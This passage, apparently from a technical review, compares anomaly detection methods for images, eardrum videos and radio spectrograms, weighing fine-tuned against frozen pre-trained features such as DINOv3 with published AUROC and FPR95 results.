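The classifier starts from the weights of DINOv3, a recent family of networks pre-trained on unlabelled images, and training updates all its layers. Its anomaly score is the total probability it assigns outside the normal groups.

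The procedure chooses the number of groups automatically before this training. It starts with a number based on how well the clusters fit held-out images, and accepts that number only if the clusters are well separated, none is small, and they stay much the same when the data is resampled. Otherwise it tries the next smaller number, down to one. It found four groups of juice bottles (one of cherry, one of orange and two of banana), three groups of cable connectors, and one group for each of the other products.

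Without these groups, the classifier could learn that cherry juice and orange pictures are each normal, and then accept a bottle of cherry juice with an orange picture on it. Using the groups raised the average AUROC from 92.9% to 94.9%. The groups changed the training for only two of the five products, so the average gain on those two was about 5 points. Splitting banana juice into two groups did not change which images counted as normal. The rule against small clusters would be a problem for a species archive, because it would keep merging rare species with others.

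Efe and Temizel also use the synthetic anomalies to choose which checkpoint to keep. They train for 30 epochs and keep the one with the lowest classification loss on a validation set of real normal images and synthetic anomalies made from other validation images, so this requires no real anomalies. They don't use the validation AUROC because it reaches 100% early in training and then can't distinguish between checkpoints. That also suggests the synthetic anomalies are easier to detect than real ones, on which the finished system scored 94.9%.

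### Photographs with several objects

Each photograph in CIFAR-10 shows one object, so the object's class is also the image's class. An ordinary photograph of a dog may also show its owner, a sofa and a television. In *Redefining Normal*, Salehi, Apostolikas and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on two collections of such scenes, Pascal VOC and COCO. They counted an image as normal if it contained a chosen object, whatever else it showed. In a harder version, they chose several objects and counted an image as normal if it contained any of them.

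The table gives AUROC in percent. Transformaly and KDAD train a student network to reproduce a pre-trained network's features on normal images, then flag images where the two networks' features differ.

| Method | VOC, one normal object | VOC, several | COCO, one normal object | COCO, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDAD | 82.8 | 58.1 | 75.4 | 52.9 |
| Transformaly | 82.5 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 46.0 |
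| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 91.8 | 48.0 | 86.7 | 52.9 |
| Salehi and colleagues' method | 95.4 | 63.0 | 94.5 | 70.2 |

The three older methods scored close to chance when there were several normal objects. The mean-shifted loss method's score fell by 44 points on VOC, although the method had worked with nine normal classes in CIFAR-10. Salehi and colleagues suggest that a model can do the method's training task without using the normal object. For example, two crops of the dog photograph can match because both show the sofa.

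The test is also harder than it may appear, because normal training images can contain the anomalous object in the background. For example, if bicycles are normal and people are the anomaly, the training data may include many people on bicycles. A picture of a person alone is then anomalous because it lacks a bicycle, which its distance from the normal images may not reveal.

Salehi and colleagues' method first fine-tunes the last two layers of a vision transformer so that a region gets matching features in a photograph and in a crop of that photograph. It compares these regions through a set of learned reference vectors, which prevents all features from becoming identical. Then it trains a student network that sees only half of each image. Salehi and colleagues set the number of reference vectors to twice the number of objects in the experiment, so the method still needs a rough count of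 the kinds of content.

On VOC with several normal objects, the method leads KDAD, the best rival, by 4.9 points. The 9-point lead that Salehi and colleagues claim is over Transformaly. The method also led outside crowded scenes. With nine normal classes, it scored 86.0% on handwritten digits, against 78.8% for the next best, and 77.6% on Fashion-MNIST, against 75.0%. On CIFAR-10 it scored 84.3%, slightly below the mean-shifted loss at 85.3%. The comparison doesn't include a nearest-neighbour detector with frozen features, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning made the mean-shifted detector fail on the crowded scenes or whether the original features would have failed too.

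### Eardrums and radio signals

In the ear study by Wang and colleagues, the assumption about the number of classes was roughly correct, but detection was difficult because healthy and infected eardrums look alike. The normal data came from 60 videos of healthy ears, cropped to the eardrum. All versions of their detector started from the same network pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Training objective | AUROC (%) |
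|---|---|
| Angular center loss | 57.7 |
| Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 59.3 |
| Both | 64.3 |
| Center loss that also pushes recoloured images away | 78.0 |
| The same, with the mean-shifted loss | 88.0 |

Neither pulling the features of healthy eardrum images together nor spreading them around their center helped much. Most of the improvement came from the recoloured stand-ins. Recolouring a random rectangle gave 78.0%, a soft-edged region 82.3%, and the whole frame 88.0%. Wang and colleagues think the partial changes introduced artificial patterns that real infections don't have.

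To limit class collision, they also put only one frame from each video into a batch, since neighbouring frames are almost identical.

The test had 10 healthy and 10 infected ears, so each of the 100 healthy-infected pairs counts for one point of AUROC. Twenty-five clinicians averaged 67.8% accuracy on the same videos, compared with 81.7% for the detector. But Wang and colleagues set the detector's threshold using 10 other abnormal videos, which a purely one-class method would not have. They trained for 5,000 epochs and give no score for frozen features, so the weak results for the first three objectives may be partly due to features deteriorating during training.

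In radio astronomy, the problem is more basic because the operators' purpose decides what counts as an anomaly. For *The ROAD to discovery*, Mesarcik, Boonstra and colleagues (2023) collected about 7,050 spectrograms, which show signal strength over time and frequency, from the LOFAR telescope in Europe. Of these, 4,687 were normal and the rest belonged to nine classes of anomaly, ranging from 56 examples of an oscillating amplifier to 550 of the galactic plane passing through the antenna's main beam. The galactic plane is not unusual, but it counts as an anomaly because its signal is unwanted.

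Mesarcik and colleagues argue that observatories have several kinds of normal data and several kinds of anomaly, so methods that make strong assumptions about the number of either don't apply directly. Their dataset can't be used to test this for the normal data, because all normal spectrograms have the same label. They also object to the pre-trained features, because spectrograms have a much wider range of signal strengths than photographs and some of their signals barely rise above the noise. If the pre-trained features don't separate the relevant content, the choice between a center loss and a contrastive loss is secondary.

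They therefore trained a network on the spectrograms to predict how patches of an image fit together and to reconstruct them. Their full system combines this network with a classifier trained on labelled anomalies. It reached an F-2 score of 0.92 (F-2 combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall) and raised false alarms on 2% of normal spectrograms. In another experiment, they removed some classes from the training set and compared the fine-tuned detector with a purely supervised one. This tests how a system handles faults that nobody has labelled, but it provides little evidence about the assumptions of one-class fine-tuning because it doesn't test what happens when the normal data has more classes.

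### When the camera or background changes

A detector can have the right number of classes and still flag a harmless change. Suppose every photo in the records shows the same beetle species and was taken with the same camera. The first entry of each feature vector depends on the animal's shape and has a standard deviation of 2. The second depends on the camera and has a standard deviation of 0.5. A new photo of that species, taken with a different camera, differs from its nearest neighbour only in the second entry, by 4. A photo of an unrecorded species differs only in the first, by 3. The nearest-neighbour score therefore ranks the recorded species as more anomalous.

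The center loss would not fix this, because the second entry accounts for only 0.25 of the total variance of 4.25 (about 6%), so shrinking it would hardly lower the loss. Whitening would make the problem worse, because dividing each entry by its standard deviation changes the scores to 8 for the recorded beetle and 1.5 for the unrecorded species. The normal images all come from one camera, so they contain almost no evidence that differences between cameras are harmless.

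In *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts*, Qu, Fu and Fan (2025) built a test of this kind from handwritten digits. They treated nine digits as normal and trained on blue, yellow and white backgrounds. During testing, normal digits appeared on a green background absent from training, while the novel digit could appear on old or new backgrounds. Deep SVDD scored 65.7%. ALAD, a detector based on a generative network, scored 17.9%, far below chance, so it usually ranked a normal digit on green as more anomalous than the novel digit.

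Qu and colleagues' method splits each image's features into a subject part and a background part, trains the two to be statistically independent, and scores only the subject. It reached 82.3% on the digits and 70.0% on photographs and drawings of kitchen utensils. Most of the other methods reached about 50% on the utensils, which is chance level. Their average precision there, about 89%, is also chance level. With eight of nine categories normal, a random ranking gives 8/9, or 88.9%, if the normal images count as the positive class.

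This method makes an assumption about backgrounds instead of classes. It requires knowing how many backgrounds the training data contains, and that number must differ from the number of subject clusters, or the two parts could swap roles. The comparison leaves out PANDA, the mean-shifted loss and frozen ImageNet features, so it doesn't show how adapted pre-trained features would perform.

Efe and Temizel tested changes in capture conditions on MVTec LOCO. For each test image, they chose at random whether to leave it unchanged, darken it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or zoom out by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes affects whether the product is correct. They then split each detector's loss of AUROC into the loss when all test images share the same altered condition and the additional loss when conditions are mixed. For example, if darkening adds 10 to every anomaly score, the ranking among darkened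 images stays the same, but a darkened normal image may now score higher than an anomaly in ordinary light.

| Detector | Original images | Mixed conditions | Points lost within a condition | Points lost by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Efe and Temizel's system, without brightness or zoom changes in training | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

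The first four detectors all score an image at least partly by its distance from normal data. The two that did best on the original images lost the most on the altered ones. A factory could recover the part of SALAD's loss that comes from mixing conditions by setting a separate threshold for each lighting and camera position, but SALAD's AUROC within each altered condition would still average only 85.6%. CSAD's ranking gets worse within each condition, and its AUROC there averages 75.0%.

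Efe and Temizel suggest that their classifier is more robust because it learned from normal and faulty versions of the same scene, taken under the same conditions. A change in lighting would then affect the evidence for both the normal and faulty classes. They have not isolated this effect, and blurring and noise in the training images may also have helped. Real camera changes can also add uneven lighting or move the product within the frame, and the test did not simulate either.

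## With current pre-trained networks, is adaptation still worth doing?

Most of the comparisons so far use ImageNet ResNets or early vision transformers. Newer networks were trained on far more images, and their frozen features detect some anomalies about as well as adapted features did a few years ago.

### The case for fine-tuning in 2021

In 2021, Fort and colleagues argued that fine-tuning large vision transformers with class labels greatly improves the detection of near-distribution anomalies. They took transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, trained all the weights to classify CIFAR-100, and used Mahalanobis distance to detect images from CIFAR-10. The best earlier AUROC on this test was about 85%, and their two transformers reached 95.5% and 96.2%. The researchers scored about 96% when they did the reverse task by eye, accepting CIFAR-10 images and rejecting CIFAR-100 ones.

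The score depended on the starting network. A ResNet pre-trained on the same collection and fine-tuned the same way scored only 81.7%, and a transformer pre-trained without labels scored 88.8%.

Fort and colleagues also compared frozen and fine-tuned features when a few real anomalies were available for training a final linear classifier. With one image from each of the ten anomalous classes, frozen features scored 88.7% and fine-tuned features 98.7%. With 100 images per class, frozen features scored 97.7%, so in this test fine-tuning on the normal images improved the score more than adding 990 labelled anomalies did.

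### A score for frozen features

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, released in May 2026, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil asked whether newer networks make both the labels and the fine-tuning unnecessary. They tested 59 pairings of a frozen network with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. The image networks included three generations of the DINO family.

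One of their two detectors, ReSCOPED, measures how typical a feature vector is of the normal ones:

1. Run the normal images through the frozen network and store their feature vectors.
2. Add noise to these vectors and train a small diffusion model to remove it. For any vector $z$, the model then gives an estimate of $s(z) = \nabla \log p(z)$, which points toward denser regions of normal features.
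3. Compute the ratio
$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\sum_i \partial s_i / \partial z_i} ,$$
whose denominator adds up how fast each entry of $s$ falls as the matching entry of $z$ rises.
4. Estimate how common each value of $T$ is among the normal training images. The rarer a new image's value, the more anomalous the image.

Suppose the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. Then $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator of the ratio is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$. With 1,000 dimensions, about 95% of normal images have a $T$ between 0.91 and 1.09. A vector at the exact center has $T = 0$. A detector based on distance to the center would give it the lowest possible anomaly score, but ReSCOPED flags it because the features of normal images almost never lie there.

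ReSCOPED's diffusion model trains in about two minutes on one graphics card, but the method also needs a noise level. Barkley and colleagues chose one by testing house numbers against celebrity faces, then used it for every task. A broad range of levels worked nearly as well.

With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as anomalies, ReSCOPED scored 94.3% using DINOv3-L, the largest DINOv3 network tested. This is close to the scores of the fine-tuned transformers of 2021, and ReSCOPED used no class labels.

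### Does the choice of score matter?

The other, much simpler detector fits one Gaussian to all the normal features and scores images by Mahalanobis distance. The next table gives AUROC in percent for three sizes of DINOv3. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are collections of images from other classes.

| Network | Score | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
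|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S (small) | Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| DINOv3-S (small) | ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| DINOv3-B (base) | Mahalanobis | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| DINOv3-B (base) | ReSCOPED | 91.9 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| DINOv3-L (large) | Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| DINOv3-L (large) | ReSCOPED | 96.9 | 85.5 | 91.0 |

With the smaller networks, which score works better depends on the task. With DINOv3-L, the two scores differ by at most one point, and network size matters far more than which score is used. A newer network is not always better. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis scoring reached 95.2% with the base-sized DINOv2 and 92.3% with the base-sized DINOv3.

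A single Gaussian works even with 200 normal classes, which is surprising because an anomaly midway between two classes should get a low anomaly score. It probably works because an unfamiliar class rarely lies midway in every direction. For example, beetles and moths might differ greatly in the first feature entry, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. An unrecorded insect may lie midway between them in the first entry but differ from both by 3 in the second. That difference alone gives it a Mahalanobis distance of 6, compared with about 1.4 for a typical normal image. Barkley and colleagues observed that anomalies moved farther from the center as the networks grew.

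### Where fine-tuned networks still lead

Fine-tuning with labels still gives the higher score on both CIFAR tests, even against a frozen network that is several years newer. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the better fine-tuned transformer from 2021 has a third less error than frozen DINOv3-L. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it has half as much error (98.5% against 97.0%).

The following results, all for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, include the pseudo-label method, the best of the label-free adaptation methods on this test.

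| Network | Adaptation | Class labels used in adaptation or scoring | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pre-trained with labels | None | No | 86.9 |
| ViT, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Fine-tuning on pseudo-labels | No | 96.7 |
| DINOv3-L | None | No | 97.0 |
| ViT-B, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Fine-tuning on true labels | Yes | 98.4 |

Someone with an unsorted archive could therefore have matched the pseudo-label method by downloading a newer network and fitting a Gaussian. Pseudo-labels might still improve the newer network, but Barkley and colleagues did not adapt DINOv3, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning would help.

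Their text experiments compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. Frozen BERT scored 96.5% at telling film reviews from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning it without class labels, partly by training against an auxiliary dataset, raised that to 98.1%. On requests to a virtual assistant, the same fine-tuning raised the score only from 81.5% to 82.1%. Qwen3-4B, a much larger model that was also frozen, scored 90.3% on the requests, a bigger improvement than fine-tuning BERT gave, but its 95.1% on the reviews was lower than frozen BERT's score.

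### Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a thousand classes

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a recent network in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used all 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as normal data and scored images by nearest neighbours. Their fine-tuning used class labels, so the results don't directly measure one-class adaptation. The table gives FPR95 in percent; lower is better.

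| Anomalies | Frozen DINOv2 | Plain fine-tuning | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Places (scenes) | 42.8 | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.0 | 36.4 | 17.4 |
| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 | 18.6 |

Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that plain fine-tuning of a foundation model (a large, general-purpose pre-trained network) makes detection worse. Fine-tuning did worse than the frozen network on three of the four sets, but by less than half a point on both sets of scenes, and it did 7 points better on textures. Its average FPR95 was slightly better, at 28.3% compared with 29.3% for the frozen network.

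They attribute the limited benefit of adaptation to the number of classes, since a single network has to learn a thousand boundaries from limited data. They therefore group the classes by meaning and by the similarity of their average features, and replace the network's last block with several copies, called experts, one for each group. A small router uses each image's features to assign it to one expert. Each expert learns to classify its own group, with one extra category for images from all the others. An expert on birds would learn to separate robins from jays, and both from trucks. The extra category resembles outlier exposure, with normal images from other groups standing in for outliers.

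The method also trains on blends of two images, a technique called mixup, and blends images less strongly if the network already recognises their class well. The experts alone reduced the average FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6%, mixup alone reduced it to 23.9%, and the full method reached 17.0%. (The four values in the table average 15.8%, so one of the published figures must be wrong.)

All of these steps, including the grouping and the choice of how strongly to blend, use class labels. The owner of an unsorted archive would have to use clusters in place of labels, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

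### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) gives one explanation for the damage. It compares fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which trains only a new last layer on frozen features. For linear networks with good pre-trained features and a large change between training and test conditions, it proves that full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on familiar data but worse on the changed data.

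The cause is visible in the gradient. Let a matrix $B$ turn an image $x$ into features, and let the new layer compute $v \cdot Bx$. For a squared error with target $y$, the gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B \,(v \cdot Bx - y)^2 = 2\,(v \cdot Bx - y)\, v x^\top .$$

Training therefore changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the training images. If an input $u$ is at right angles to every training image $x$, then $x^\top u = 0$ and its features $Bu$ stay the same. Suppose the original network gives a beetle the feature value 2 both in field photographs, $x = (1, 0)$, and in museum photographs, $u = (0, 1)$. Fine-tuning on field photographs may raise their value to 3, while the value for museum photographs stays at 2. Because the two values no longer match, a nearest-neighbour detector could raise a false alarm on a museum photograph of the same species.

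The suggested remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. Once $v$ fits the data, the error $v \cdot Bx - y$ is small, so the features change less. Zhao and colleagues trained the last layer alone for three epochs before their plain fine-tuning, to keep training stable. This may have reduced distortion, but they still got worse results on three sets.

This theory concerns how accurately a classifier labels known classes under new conditions, not how well it detects unknown ones. Among the one-class methods, it applies most directly to pseudo-labels, because that method also adds an untrained layer to a pre-trained network. The center loss has no such layer to train first.

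### Domain feature collapse

Under a second account, the damage should depend on how narrow the normal data is. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) divide an image's content into class features, which separate the classes, and domain features, which show what general kind of image it is. All the images in a set of tissue slides share a domain, so recognising an image as a slide doesn't help to tell one tissue from another.

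Yang and colleagues model supervised training as minimising

$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y) ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalises features $z$ for retaining information about the image $x$, and the second rewards information about the label $y$. If the domain features are independent of the class features and every training image has the same domain, retaining domain information adds to the first term without improving the second. The optimum therefore discards it completely. A detector using those features may then accept a handwritten digit as tissue. (With "normal" as the only label, nothing in the image helps to predict it, so the same argument leads to a constant output.)

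Yang and colleagues used 11 narrow datasets for their main experiment, including butterflies, satellite images, leaf diseases and tissue slides. They held out a third of the classes in each as in-domain anomalies and used unrelated images, such as digits and street scenes, as out-of-domain anomalies. The table gives averages for a small DINOv2 network, leaving out a rock dataset that they treat separately.

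| Detector | FPR95, in-domain | FPR95, out-of-domain | AUROC, in-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 | 65.1 | 99.6 |
| Fine-tuned with labels, nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuned with labels, Mahalanobis | 62.5 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 93.4 |
| Frozen filter, then fine-tuned with Mahalanobis | 62.1 | 2.9 | 76.1 | 99.0 |

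Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes within the domain by about 11 AUROC points but made the detector accept many unrelated images. For a species service, the in-domain result matters more, since most unrecorded species will look like insects rather than digits. Even within the domain, the fine-tuned detector missed over 60% of anomalies at the usual threshold.

The last row combines both kinds of features. A frozen network first rejects any image whose distance to its 50th-nearest normal neighbour exceeds that of 99% of the training images. The fine-tuned network then scores the rest. This restores nearly all of the out-of-domain detection, but the filter will flag about 1% of normal images whatever the second stage does. It also works poorly when the normal data contains outliers. The rock dataset, for example, includes a picture of a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the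 threshold so far that the filtered nearest-neighbour detector, built on a fine-tuned ResNet, still accepted 52.5% of unrelated images. Setting the threshold to include 98% of the training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%.

Real networks do not reach the optimum in the proof. A fine-tuned DINOv2 with Mahalanobis scoring still rejected over 80% of unrelated images, so it kept a good deal of domain information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure the lost information directly. But the theory would explain why plain fine-tuning did much less harm on ImageNet, whose classes span many domains.

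### When richer features hide the anomaly

*No Free Lunch* (Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen, 2023) argues that adaptation will not become pointless even if larger frozen networks keep improving. A richer network records more attributes of each image, and ordinary variation in the irrelevant attributes can hide an unusual value in the one that matters.

They illustrate the problem with an explorer looking for unusual stones. One stone is the largest, another the hardest and a third the softest. The more attributes the explorer considers, the less a stone stands out for being extreme in any one of them.

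In their mathematical model, normal images have $d$ independent attributes, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An anomaly differs only by a shift of $\Delta$ in one attribute. The detector scores images by their squared distance from the center, which averages $d$ for normal images, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. The shift adds $\Delta^2$ on average, so relative to the normal spread it counts for

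$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}} .$$

For large $d$, the gap between the shares of anomalies and normal images flagged shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The following values assume a shift of 4 and a threshold that flags 5% of normal images.

| Attributes in the features | Anomalies flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10% |

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one. Nobody knows in advance which attribute will be anomalous, so choosing the set requires an assumption about the anomalies.

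Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in medical records, with healthy patients as normal data and diabetic patients as anomalies. The AUROC of a nearest-neighbour detector rose as they increased the number of attributes from one to four, then fell with each further attribute up to eight. They added the attributes in order of relevance, so the later ones were bound to be less useful, but this did not guarantee that they would lower the AUROC.

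They then tested image detectors on attributes other than the type of object. Frozen features, PANDA, the mean-shifted loss and CSI all had trouble detecting cars seen from an unusual angle and faces with an unusual expression. Detection improved notably when they trained a linear classifier on the same features with examples of the anomalies. The features therefore contained the relevant information, but distances between images did not reflect it. Adaptation did not solve the problem either, because none of these methods had information about which attribute mattered.

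The model describes what happens when a network adds irrelevant attributes and nothing else changes. A larger network may also make the relevant differences bigger, so the gains from larger DINOv3 networks need not contradict this argument. Most of the image tests by Barkley and colleagues involve detecting a new kind of object or scene, which pre-training tends to make prominent. On narrow datasets, where classes may differ in a leaf's spots or a butterfly's markings, frozen DINOv2 averaged only 65.1%. Fine-tuning on class labels raised this average by directing the features toward the differences that separate the classes.

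### Anomalies that were in the pre-training data

Anomalies are easier to detect with frozen features if their classes appeared in the pre-training data. Adapted features start from the frozen ones, so they benefit too, and neither result shows how the detector would handle content that was absent from pre-training. This overlap may also make adaptation look less useful than it is, because it leaves fewer errors to correct.

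This probably affects most of the results above. The CIFAR-10 classes are everyday animals and vehicles, which any large collection of photographs will include. Fort and colleagues compare what a transformer gains from broad pre-training to people's familiarity with common objects.

A separate kind of overlap, between the anomalies and the normal classes, usually makes detectors look worse. Fort and colleagues point out that the automobiles in CIFAR-10 include vans, which also appear among the buses in CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) measured this overlap for ImageNet by inspecting 400 random images from each common anomaly set. They found objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 59.5% of images from Places, 41.6% from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from a set of iNaturalist plants. Some whole categories overlapped, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay"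 in ImageNet. In other cases, an object from a normal class was only in the background.

These figures change how to read the mixture-of-experts results, assuming Zhao and colleagues used the standard selections. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of images with normal objects would accept about 57% of the Places pictures. Frozen DINOv2 accepted 42.8% and the mixture of experts 24.3%, so part of the apparent gain may come from rejecting pictures that do contain ImageNet objects. Almost none of the iNaturalist pictures contain such objects, and the frozen network was already close to the best possible result on them. Plain fine-tuning nearly doubled the errors on that set, which is the table's most convincing evidence of harm from fine-tuning.

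To provide a cleaner test, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, the set of 64 classes that Zhang and colleagues used as anomalies. They checked every image themselves, with a network's top five predictions displayed as a reminder of what to look for. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, and any doubtful case. This left 5,879 images.

NINCO also solves the pre-training problem for Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was trained only on standard ImageNet, but not for networks trained on larger collections. One of NINCO's classes comes from ImageNet-21k, and more than half come from iNaturalist photographs, which a web-scale collection could easily include. DINOv3-L's 90.8% on NINCO may therefore be partly due to some of the anomalies appearing in its training data.

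Yang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that DINOv2 was already familiar with the test images. They used chest X-rays as anomalies for a detector trained on colon tissue, and assumed DINOv2 had seen neither. The frozen network accepted only 0.1% of the X-rays as normal. But X-rays look nothing like stained tissue, so the result is weak evidence about near-distribution anomalies.

Fort and colleagues ran a stricter test on DNA by splitting the data by date. The normal data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the anomalies from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pre-trained a network only on DNA from the normal classes and from classes discovered in between, so the pre-training data contained none of the anomalous classes. After fine-tuning with labels, the network scored 77.5%, compared with about 65% for one trained from scratch. When they added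 one known example per anomalous class, the score was 84.4% with fine-tuning and 75.3% without, so fine-tuning still made a difference of 9 points when the anomalous classes were absent from pre-training. Short fragments of DNA are harder to classify than photographs, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the lack of overlap alone.
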